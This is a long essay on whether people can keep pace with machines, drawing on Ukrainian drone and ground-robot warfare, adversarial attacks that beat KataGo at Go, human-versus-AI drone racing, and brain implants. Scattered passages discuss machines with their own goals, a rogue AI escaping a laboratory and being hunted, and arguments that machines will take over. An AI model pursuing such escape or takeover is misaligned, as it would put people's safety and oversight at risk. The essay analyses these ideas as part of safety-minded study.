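The 3rd Assault Brigade reported in July 2025 that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its machines. By its account, flying drones and ground robots loaded with explosives attacked a fortified position. One robot blew up at a dugout, the survivors surrendered as another approached, and drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade published video, but the account of the assault comes from the brigade itself. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced a very similar success as the first of the war, which it was not if the brigade's account is true. Officials did not say where the success he announced had happened, and Newsmax notes that nobody could independently verify it.

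Also in the summer of 2025, the brigade's NC13 company used a single robot, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, to defend a crossroads for 45 days. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the operator was about 10 kilometres away. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones overhead found the targets. The unit says no Russians got through and it lost nobody.

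"Defended" needs qualification. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot drove to the crossroads each day and withdrew under cover each evening. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) reports that its gun holds 300 rounds, which is 30 to 40 seconds of continuous fire. The story first came out in an interview that the company commander gave to the robot's manufacturer, and both the manufacturer and the unit had good reason to present it favorably.

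The most significant action of 2026 was Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman that began in late spring and ended in October. The 3rd Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, says it retook 277 square kilometres. Other evidence broadly supports this. On 8 September the French analyst Clément Molin estimated from satellite images and geolocated footage that Ukraine had probably already liberated more than 200 square kilometres, according to Kyiv Independent's *Through the fog of war, Ukraine reveals 'Operation Vivaldi' counterattack near Lyman*. Russian military bloggers also complained of the advance. Russia's defence ministry called the reported gains a diversion and admitted only to failed raids by small groups, according to Soha's *Kế nghi binh của Ukraine khiến Nga tổn thất 2.000 quân*.

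How much the robots contributed is far less certain. According to the corps, some of them fired grenade launchers at Russian positions and then exploded inside them. Heavy drones carried others behind Russian lines, and crews turned old armoured personnel carriers into driverless bombs. The Institute for the Study of War gives most weight to the fact that Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached strong fortifications without coming under drone attack. Its analysts take this as a sign that Ukraine had suppressed Russia's drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*.

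Many people were still exposed to enemy fire. The corps commander put Russian casualties above 8,000 and Ukrainian casualties at a seventh of that, according to Censor.NET's *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"*. Even if a ratio so favorable to Ukraine is right, more than 1,100 Ukrainians were killed or wounded.

A reported battle two weeks after the operation ended suggests that drones can stop ground robots that lack that protection from the air. Russian channels say that 28 Ukrainian ground robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges, attacked near Lyman on 28 October, and that Russian drones stopped them all. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* found no Ukrainian confirmation of the attack by 6 November, and it remains unclear whether infantry took part. Some Ukrainian media still celebrated it as a historic first, which shows that both sides readily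 use robot battles for publicity.

### Jammers, cables, nets and shotguns

The contest between small attack drones and the soldiers they target shows more clearly how fast each side adapts. The dates are approximate because units adopt new equipment at different times.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video by radio to the goggles of its pilot, who steers the drone and its explosive into the target. Volunteers and small workshops began converting racing drones for this purpose in 2022, and by the second half of 2023 both armies were using them in large numbers.

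Soldiers responded with jammers, transmitters that block the pilot's signal with radio noise. A drone is most vulnerable at the end of its flight, when it is far from the pilot, close to the jammer and often too low for a clear radio path. Jammers were common on vehicles and in trenches by early 2024, within about a year of the drones' spread. Pilots then switched to other frequencies, and soldiers adapted jammers to cover those too, sometimes within weeks.

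A fibre-optic drone has no radio signal to jam, because it is controlled through a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it for 10 kilometres or more. Ukrainian specialists examined a Russian example in spring 2024, Russian units used such drones heavily against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region the following winter, and Ukraine built its own in quantity during 2025. The drones went from first examples to wide use in about a year. However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

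Onboard tracking developed at roughly the same time. The pilot still chooses the target, but software then follows its image and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if a jammer cuts the link. Interviews by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggest that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A tracking module costs 50 to 100 dollars. With a 500-dollar drone, each hit costs about 3,300 dollars at a 15 per cent success rate, but only 800 dollars with a 100-dollar module and a 75 per cent rate. Some of the people interviewed make these systems, so the figures may be too favourable. Adoption started slowly. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it produced about two million drones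 in all.

Jamming does little against drones that are steered by cable or have already locked on to a target, so soldiers turned to defences that work however a drone is steered. They hung nets over supply roads to catch the propellers, especially from early 2025, and carried shotguns, because spreading pellets are more likely to hit a small, fast target. Pilots had started ramming enemy reconnaissance drones with their own in 2024, and manufacturers went on to build drones designed for interception. These defences spread within months of the drones they were meant to stop.

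People did nearly all of this adapting. The tracking software reacts to a moving target in flight, but it does not work out a new tactic after encountering a net. To improve it, engineers have to collect examples and retrain it. VTC News' *Ukraine phát triển robot mặt đất tích hợp AI* describes how the company TechUnity trains its AI on combat video and tens of thousands of simulated examples, then tests it on hundreds of real recordings.

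Soldiers have also started moving in smaller groups, because large ones attract drones. At the end of November 2026, Russian infantry near Lyman were still trying to slip through Ukrainian lines in groups of two to four (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). Moving in smaller groups helps soldiers survive but makes it harder for them to capture anything. By then, Ukraine had already sent explosive ground robots after such groups.

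Ground robots are slow, mostly cross open ground, and have become a favourite target. Ukrainian companies are fitting them with net launchers, machine guns and jammers, according to Fakti.bg's *BI: Ukrainian Robots Are Already Taking Down Russian FPV Drones*. Some of these robots have brought down individual drones, but most of the systems are still in testing or limited use. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads the robotics unit of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, says it would be wrong to promise a complete change in the zone around the front within a year.

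### How much the machines do alone

CSIS found that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield independently finds, selects and attacks targets, but Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, writes that full autonomy is increasingly common among flying drones on both sides. They may disagree partly because CSIS relied on information from the earlier part of this period. They may also define autonomy differently, because a drone that finishes an attack after a pilot has picked the target is autonomous only for the last few hundred metres.

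Autonomy is harder on the ground, where mud, craters and rubble confuse a machine's sensors. Operators usually have to steer a robot all the way, and it may get stuck if the link fails. Developers are adding functions such as having the robot retrace its route when it loses contact. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that in November 2026 a robot from the National Guard's Khartiia corps drove nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it. This was an advance in driving, but the robot did not choose its destination or purpose.

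The communication link is a weakness, partly because the company that provides it can cut it off. Ukrainian operators rely heavily on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which is harder to jam than ordinary radio. In February 2026, Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals, which weakened Russia's robots. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that this had given Ukraine an advantage that might not last.

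Robots also need people to load their guns, charge their batteries, repair their tracks and bring them within reach of the front. They need replacing constantly. UNIAN reports that a platoon commander told the Associated Press his unit could lose three or four in a week. Bidochko describes a wounded Ukrainian who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. The rescue was well worth the lost robots to his comrades, but it depended on people who could supply a seventh, and on the mines and factories that provided the materials and parts. A machine economy would have to run those mines and factories without people.

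### Who gives the orders

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct people in many future military teams. They compare these teams to minotaurs, with a machine for the head and people for the body. The military analyst Paul Scharre had compared future teams of people and machines to centaurs, in which a human head directs a powerful animal body. Most people who imagine robot soldiers likewise expect a human to stay in charge while machines replace the soldier's body.

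Their main reason is that AI is advancing faster than robotics. Software can already combine reports from drones, satellites and cameras to pick out a tank, but no robot is good at clearing a building or digging a trench. Similarly, in Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide what to fetch and people fetch it. Sparrow and Henschke add that people tend to trust a machine that is usually right (automation bias). A soldier who ignores good advice from an AI also puts comrades at risk, so over time the advice will in effect become an order. They also argue that an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't.

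The war supports Sparrow and Henschke's view of robot bodies. Ground robots struggle with the terrain the two said would defeat them, and people still do the loading and repairs. Armies are also handing some mental work to software. According to its founder, a Ukrainian system called Griselda replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in transcribing and analysing intercepted Russian messages. Software that sorts the information officers see can influence their decisions long before armies let it give orders.

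But the robots that fight in Ukraine are mostly centaurs, because people can control them remotely. Sparrow and Henschke compare how well AI can do a soldier's thinking with how well robots can do a soldier's physical work. Over a radio link, a person can do the thinking for a robot several kilometres away, so a clumsy machine with almost no intelligence can take over a dangerous job such as carrying ammunition across open ground. Machines have therefore taken over some of soldiers' physical work before any AI has visibly taken command of the troops. According to Bidochko, officers of the 3rd Army Corps even say that robots have let junior officers decide more for themselves, because everyone sees the same live picture.

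This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about the longer term. If officers almost never reject a machine's recommendations, a human signature on each order is weak evidence that a human is choosing. Sparrow and Henschke also accept that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad that follows an AI is a minotaur, but the army it belongs to is still a centaur if a human general sets the AI's objectives.

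Sparrow and Henschke find no decisive moral objection to minotaurs, teams in which an AI commands human soldiers. An AI that won battles with fewer losses would save lives, and although it seems wrong for a machine to send people to their deaths, human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end. The strongest remaining worry is responsibility, because parents would want to know whom to blame for their child's death. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

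### Machines with goals of their own

No robot in Ukraine is an adversary in its own right. When one fires, retreats or drives into a dugout, it carries out the intentions of the people who sent it, so its successes and losses are not evidence of how likely a machine is to turn against its makers. Nobody can determine from the war whether instrumental convergence would occur in practice.

The war in Ukraine shows why people would build machines that are harder to stop. Each side can stop the other's drones by jamming their links, so each army tries to make drones that keep working without one. Such a drone is more useful to its owner, but once the link is lost, the owner can't call it back either. This can happen without anyone wanting it, as with Butler's competing manufacturers. Current drones are safe in this respect mainly because they fly for minutes and then explode or run out of power.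 The same design would be much more dangerous in a machine that could recharge and choose new targets.

Russian soldiers surrendered to robots because they expected the people operating them to take prisoners. A machine with its own goals, however, might have no use for prisoners, and people would have little reason to trust its promise to spare them, which is a small-scale case of Goldstein's commitment problem.

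Nets and shotguns would work just as well against a drone flown by a hostile AI, and jammers would still disrupt any machines that depended on radio to coordinate. But in Ukraine, people had months to develop each countermeasure, partly because their opponents also needed months to design, build and distribute the next weapon. An AI would still have to wait for factories to make new hardware, but it might revise tactics and software much faster than human armies do.

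## People against superhuman machines in Go and drone racing

People may be able to stay ahead of machines by adapting. A machine may be better at the task its makers trained it for, but a person can look for its weakness and change tactics. The war in Ukraine can't test this claim, because people do most of the adapting on both sides, but games and races match a person against a machine that nobody is steering. The most striking human victories over such machines came in the board game Go, but only after a computer program had found the machine's weakness.

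### A beginner's strategy that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and compete to control the larger area. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Each position examined counts as a visit, and around a hundred visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

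Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not learn from these games, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. The attacker could also run KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring used for computer Go. The researchers closed this loophole and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

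The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it, capturing so many stones at once that the game is decided. KataGo could usually escape by capturing some of the surrounding stones in time. But for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

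The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and it ranked among the beginners on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats every human champion. A machine can be far above human level on average and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit.

### Why a ring confuses the program

Wu suspects that KataGo's network miscounts liberties. At each step of the calculation, each point on the board receives information only from nearby points, so the network has to add up a large group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring, a count can return to its starting point and be added again. The network might then count twelve liberties for a group that has only six, making the group look safe. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand,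 so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a small-board position in which Black was winning, but their program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right.

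However, the program in that test, unlike KataGo, used a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. It still had the same weakness, so Wu's account is incomplete at best. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is learning by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that punishes the mistake.

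### What Kellin Pelrine learned

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on both studies, learned from the attacker's games how to encircle rings himself. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

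These games are evidence that people can adapt. Pelrine worked out a general idea from a modest number of examples and used it against programs that the attacking program had not trained on. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. But people learned to exploit the flaw quickly only after a program had found it, which took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor. Professionals and enthusiasts had by then used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

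The attack on KataGo bears on Vermeer's proposal to send a hunter AI after a rogue one. He assumed that the hunter would have to be about as capable as its target, but the Go attacker was far weaker than KataGo in general. It won because it could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed. If a rogue AI escaped from a laboratory, its developer would probably still have a copy for the hunter to practise against, an advantage Vermeer's comparison leaves out. This advantage would shrink as the escaped AI changed itself.

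### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against the retrained network at 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the network at 4,096 visits, still by encircling a ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own method, with far more practice on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's network with the vision transformer. The table gives the results when the repaired program examined 65,536 positions per move. For the first two repairs, that is far more than the program needs for superhuman play.

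| Repair | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. A fresh attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search also helps. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536. Yet the researchers found a working attack in every case, often using a small fraction of the computing power needed to train the defender. One new attack, which didn't use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

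The repaired programs learned to handle particular rings rather than the general idea. An attacker that made the ring larger, or put fewer stones inside it, could win again, although a human who understood the danger would hardly notice the difference. People have the advantage here because they can explain the defence to a novice in a few sentences.

After the first repair, the original attack still worked for Pelrine, but it had become difficult to carry out. Against the December 2023 network, one version took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. With a larger ring, he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. He could not make the two-stone attack work at 256 or 512 visits, although a program could do so reliably.

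Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust to rings but still vulnerable. More recently, Shin Jin-seo, the leading professional, reportedly beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without encircling a ring. If so, although he still needed the head start, the best human may be closer to the best programs in ordinary play than most people assumed.

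### Drone racing

Drone racing demands instant reactions, unlike Go, where a player can think for minutes. Human racers steer by onboard video, like the drone pilots in Ukraine, and in 2019 they were still much faster than machines. According to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, the professional Gabriel Kocher flew the course of a million-dollar AI contest in 6 seconds, about half the time the winning AI had needed.

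Three years later the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champions in head-to-head races. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described it in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Swift raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the track. All the drones had the same weight, shape and motors, and Swift used only its own camera and motion sensor. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for a human pilot, but its camera delivered fewer images per second than the pilots' cameras.

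Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. A fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about one time in five, so the win count alone is weak evidence that Swift was better. In its ten defeats, it collided with the opponent four times, hit a gate four times and was slower twice. It had not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could disrupt its vision, whereas the human pilots coped with both.

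Better sensing gave another AI pilot a large advantage when it outraced the same three champions in separate time trials in Zurich in June 2022. According to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), a motion-capture system tracked the drone's position almost perfectly. The human pilots did not have this help, and a drone would not have it outside a hall equipped for it.

The AI drones in the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 had no such help. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) explains that each had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor and flew through identical square gates. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat the other AI teams and then three human former world champions. It completed two laps in 16.56 seconds at speeds of up to 102 kilometres an hour, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered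 racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Its controller had learned through millions of attempts in a simulator.

According to Al Zaabi (2026), in *Human versus machine*, the organiser's chief executive said that the AI won because the human made a mistake. That may be true of the deciding race, but avoiding mistakes is part of racing.

In January 2026 a human pilot, the South Korean world champion MinChan Kim, beat the AI drone of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a nine-race final that was tied 4–4 before the last race. The drone had set the event's fastest AI lap, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim often let it take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that it hit a gate in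 the last race. A researcher on the AI team told the newspaper that Kim, unlike the AI drone, could recover from a crash, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could make the AI drone lose control.

A single final that close is weak evidence of who is faster, but how Kim won supports the claim about adaptability. He changed his tactics to suit a fast opponent that sometimes crashed. When four AI drones raced each other that day, they adapted poorly. Two hit gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course, and only one finished. Machines trained to fly alone still have trouble when other drones disturb the air and block their view.

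AI is also catching up with human drivers in full-sized racing cars. At Abu Dhabi's first contest in 2024, the best AI was 10 seconds a lap slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, but *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that AI improved drastically the next season.

### Table tennis and running

Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony, improved even faster. In April 2025 it beat three of five elite amateurs, who had each played for more than ten years, but lost to both professionals it faced. It took 7 of 13 games from the amateurs and 1 of 7 from the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Most of the points people won came from fast topspin shots. Clubic's *Sony montre que l’IA peut désormais rivaliser avec l’humain dans le réel* reports that Ace beat one of two professionals in December and three in March 2026, including Miyuu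 Kihara, who was in the women's top 25. By then it could hit the ball as hard as its opponents.

The matches followed official rules and had licensed umpires, but Ace had an advantage in sensing the ball. It tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court and measures its spin with three further systems. It takes 10.2 milliseconds to locate the ball, during which a shot at 20 metres a second travels about 20 centimetres. If a person takes a fifth of a second to react, the same shot travels 4 metres in that time, more than the length of the table.

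Human players make up for this by reading an opponent's body, which does not work against Ace. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it, said she could not tell which shots were difficult for it, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Nobody has published results from professionals playing hundreds of games against an unchanging version of Ace, so it is hard to know whether Ace has a weakness like KataGo's.

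Humanoid robots depend even more on prepared surroundings. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. The humanoids there could not see for themselves and relied on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Ding also fed the robot easy balls to keep the rally going. Still, 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) reports that some of her shots landed much wider than those in the robot's training, and that it stepped across to return them, which surprised one team's leader. The maker had started the table tennis project only in April.

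A humanoid robot ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 faster than the human record. A year earlier, the fastest robot in the first such race took about two hours and forty minutes. A road race tests speed and endurance on a known route, with no opponent trying to exploit the robot's weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence of adaptability.

### Teams of people and machines

People might not need to beat machines unaided if a person and a machine working together could beat either one alone. Chess once seemed to show that they could. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he helped start a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way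 of working with the machine mattered more than being a strong player.

That advantage faded as chess programs improved. A person who overrules a program that is almost always right usually makes the move worse. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to use computers, and their skill now lies mostly in choosing what to analyse and for how long. Nearly all their top-level games end in draws.

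In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern in other work by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

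The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance above either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. People who are better at the task also seem to be better at judging when to trust the machine.

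Teams did worst at making decisions and better at creating things such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Most of the experiments tested AI older than today's, and many only had people accept or reject a machine's answer. Teams might do better if people and machines divided the work better.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The trial gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those with ordinary reference works, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a more hopeful result in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with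 AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the experiment did not test AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything.

In Go, a person who knew about rings might help KataGo by watching its games and stepping in when one formed, even though they could not improve its ordinary moves. They would need to know about the weakness beforehand. They would also have to leave every other decision to the machine, which the experiments suggest is harder than it sounds.

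### How long a human lead lasts

Once developers know of a specific weakness, they can often remove it within months. The original attack on KataGo stopped working about five months after retraining began, and in eight months Ace went from losing to both its professional opponents to beating one. Broader weaknesses last longer. Attackers could still encircle KataGo's rings of stones a year and a half after the first repair. In 2022, Swift could not recover from a crash, and the machine that lost to Kim had the same problem in January 2026, although racing teams may have put more effort into speed than into fixing this.

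How long a weakness lasts depends partly on how easily engineers can reproduce it. A simulator can set up a ring on a Go board and replay it millions of times. Turbulence from a nearby drone, or the glare of unfamiliar lights, is much harder to simulate accurately. In all these contests, people also had the job of retraining the systems between matches. An AI system that could work out why it lost and retrain itself might fix its weaknesses in days, at least those that a simulator can reproduce.

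People also need chances to fail. Pelrine could lose 20 games against the repaired KataGo and then try again, and Kim could lose four races. But people might get no second attempt against a machine that was trying to disable humanity. Their best chance to adapt would come earlier, while they could still test a copy of the machine as often as they liked without the machine learning from the tests.

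## Cyborgs, brain implants and embryo selection as ways to keep up

People who competed against machines in Go and drone racing relied on the brains and reflexes they were born with. Advocates of human enhancement (raising human abilities with implants, drugs or genetic selection) think people will not stay ahead for long unless they improve on those natural abilities. Some want to connect brains to computers, and others want to have more intelligent children.

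### Upgrade or be ruled

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines will become more intelligent than people, making a takeover all but inevitable. He expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". In his account, companies automate because it is profitable, and armies give their weapons more autonomy because their rivals do, so no single army can safely stop. Machines that rewrite their own programs need not seek power at first, but any that happen to develop something like a will to survive will be harder to switch off. A machine's mind can also grow almost without limit and travel into space, while the skull limits the size of a human brain.

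Butler's points about companies and armies still hold. The point about survival applies only to machines that change themselves without supervision. Warwick's timetable proved wrong, since the book's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. The reviewer John Durant objected that computers are expressions of human power, because "we use the machines; they don't use us". He also wondered why Warwick kept doing research in cybernetics if he believed all this.

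Warwick's answer, as Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) puts it, was that people should start becoming more like the machines. In August 1998 he had a chip put in his arm that let a computer track him around his department, as Warwick (2000) describes in *Cyborg 1.0*. In March 2002 surgeons in Oxford pushed an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the main nerve of his left arm. From New York, he then opened and closed a robotic hand in Reading over the internet, and sensors in its fingertips sent signals back to his nerve. His wife, Irena, had simpler electrodes in her arm, and the two exchanged pulses. The surgeons took the array out after about three months.

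The electrodes were in Warwick's and his wife's arms, and each pulse conveyed about as much information as a tap on the shoulder, though Vice later wrote that he had let her brain waves take control of his body. The experiment showed that a healthy person could safely connect a nerve to a machine for a few months. It did not make Warwick better at thinking, which is where he expected machines to outdo people.

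The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar appeal in 2001, in an interview with the German magazine *Focus*. Newspapers presented it as a call for genetic engineering, under headlines such as The Guardian's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001). *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published his own wording, which gives genetics a smaller role. Hawking thought genetics could improve the human race, but slowly, because the effect of a change takes about 18 years to appear, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become 4,096 times faster in 18 years. He therefore considered connecting brains directly to computers the urgent task. Sue Mayer, who directed the policy group GeneWatch, told the Guardian that it was naive to think genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers, and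 Hawking partly agreed, in that he thought genetic engineering would work slowly.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has put the most money behind the idea. In 2018 he said the company's long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI, "because we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." Neuralink's current implants are for people with paralysis, but the company plans to offer voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to investment analysts at Contrary Research.

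### From nerve cells to a cursor

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Neuralink's version is about the size of a coin and replaces a small piece of skull. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hand and arm. When a nerve cell near an electrode fires, the voltage there briefly spikes. The implant counts these spikes and sends the counts out by radio.

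Software has to learn how the counts relate to the movements the patient intends. The patient watches a cursor move on a screen and tries to move a paralysed hand with it, while the computer records how often each cell fires. One cell might fire 20 times a second at rest, 35 times when the patient tries to move right and 5 times when the patient tries to move left. The software could then set the cursor's horizontal speed in proportion to that cell's rate minus 20. A single cell is unreliable, so the software uses a weighted sum of the rates of hundreds of cells, chooses the weights that best reproduce the movements in the recording, and updates the cursor many times a second. Other firing patterns, such as the one produced by trying to bend a finger, can stand for a click or a letter.

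Researchers usually measure performance in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a common test, the patient has to click on one highlighted square in a grid, and the score is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*) / *t*,

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* the number of correct clicks, *E* the number of wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 50 correct clicks and 10 wrong ones in a minute scores 6.5 bits per second.

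### What patients could do by the end of 2026

Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024. Two years later it had 21 participants, in trials that now cover the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French digest of the company's announcements. By late November 2026 it had more than 30. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. The agency has approved the study but not the implant, and Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or for how long, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

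Participants use the implant to control computers, phones and in some cases a robotic arm, which one of them has used to feed himself. Neuralink reports that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a huge gain for people who cannot move their hands. So far, though, the implant offers able-bodied people little help in keeping up with machines, because even the best users do only about as well after brain surgery as a healthy person with a mouse that costs a few dollars.

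The main known complication is that the threads can slip out of the brain tissue. Many did in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, leaving 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working, and in the second patient 39 per cent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. These are the company's own figures on a small group, and few of the implants are more than two years old, so the figures cannot show how the electrodes will perform after ten years.

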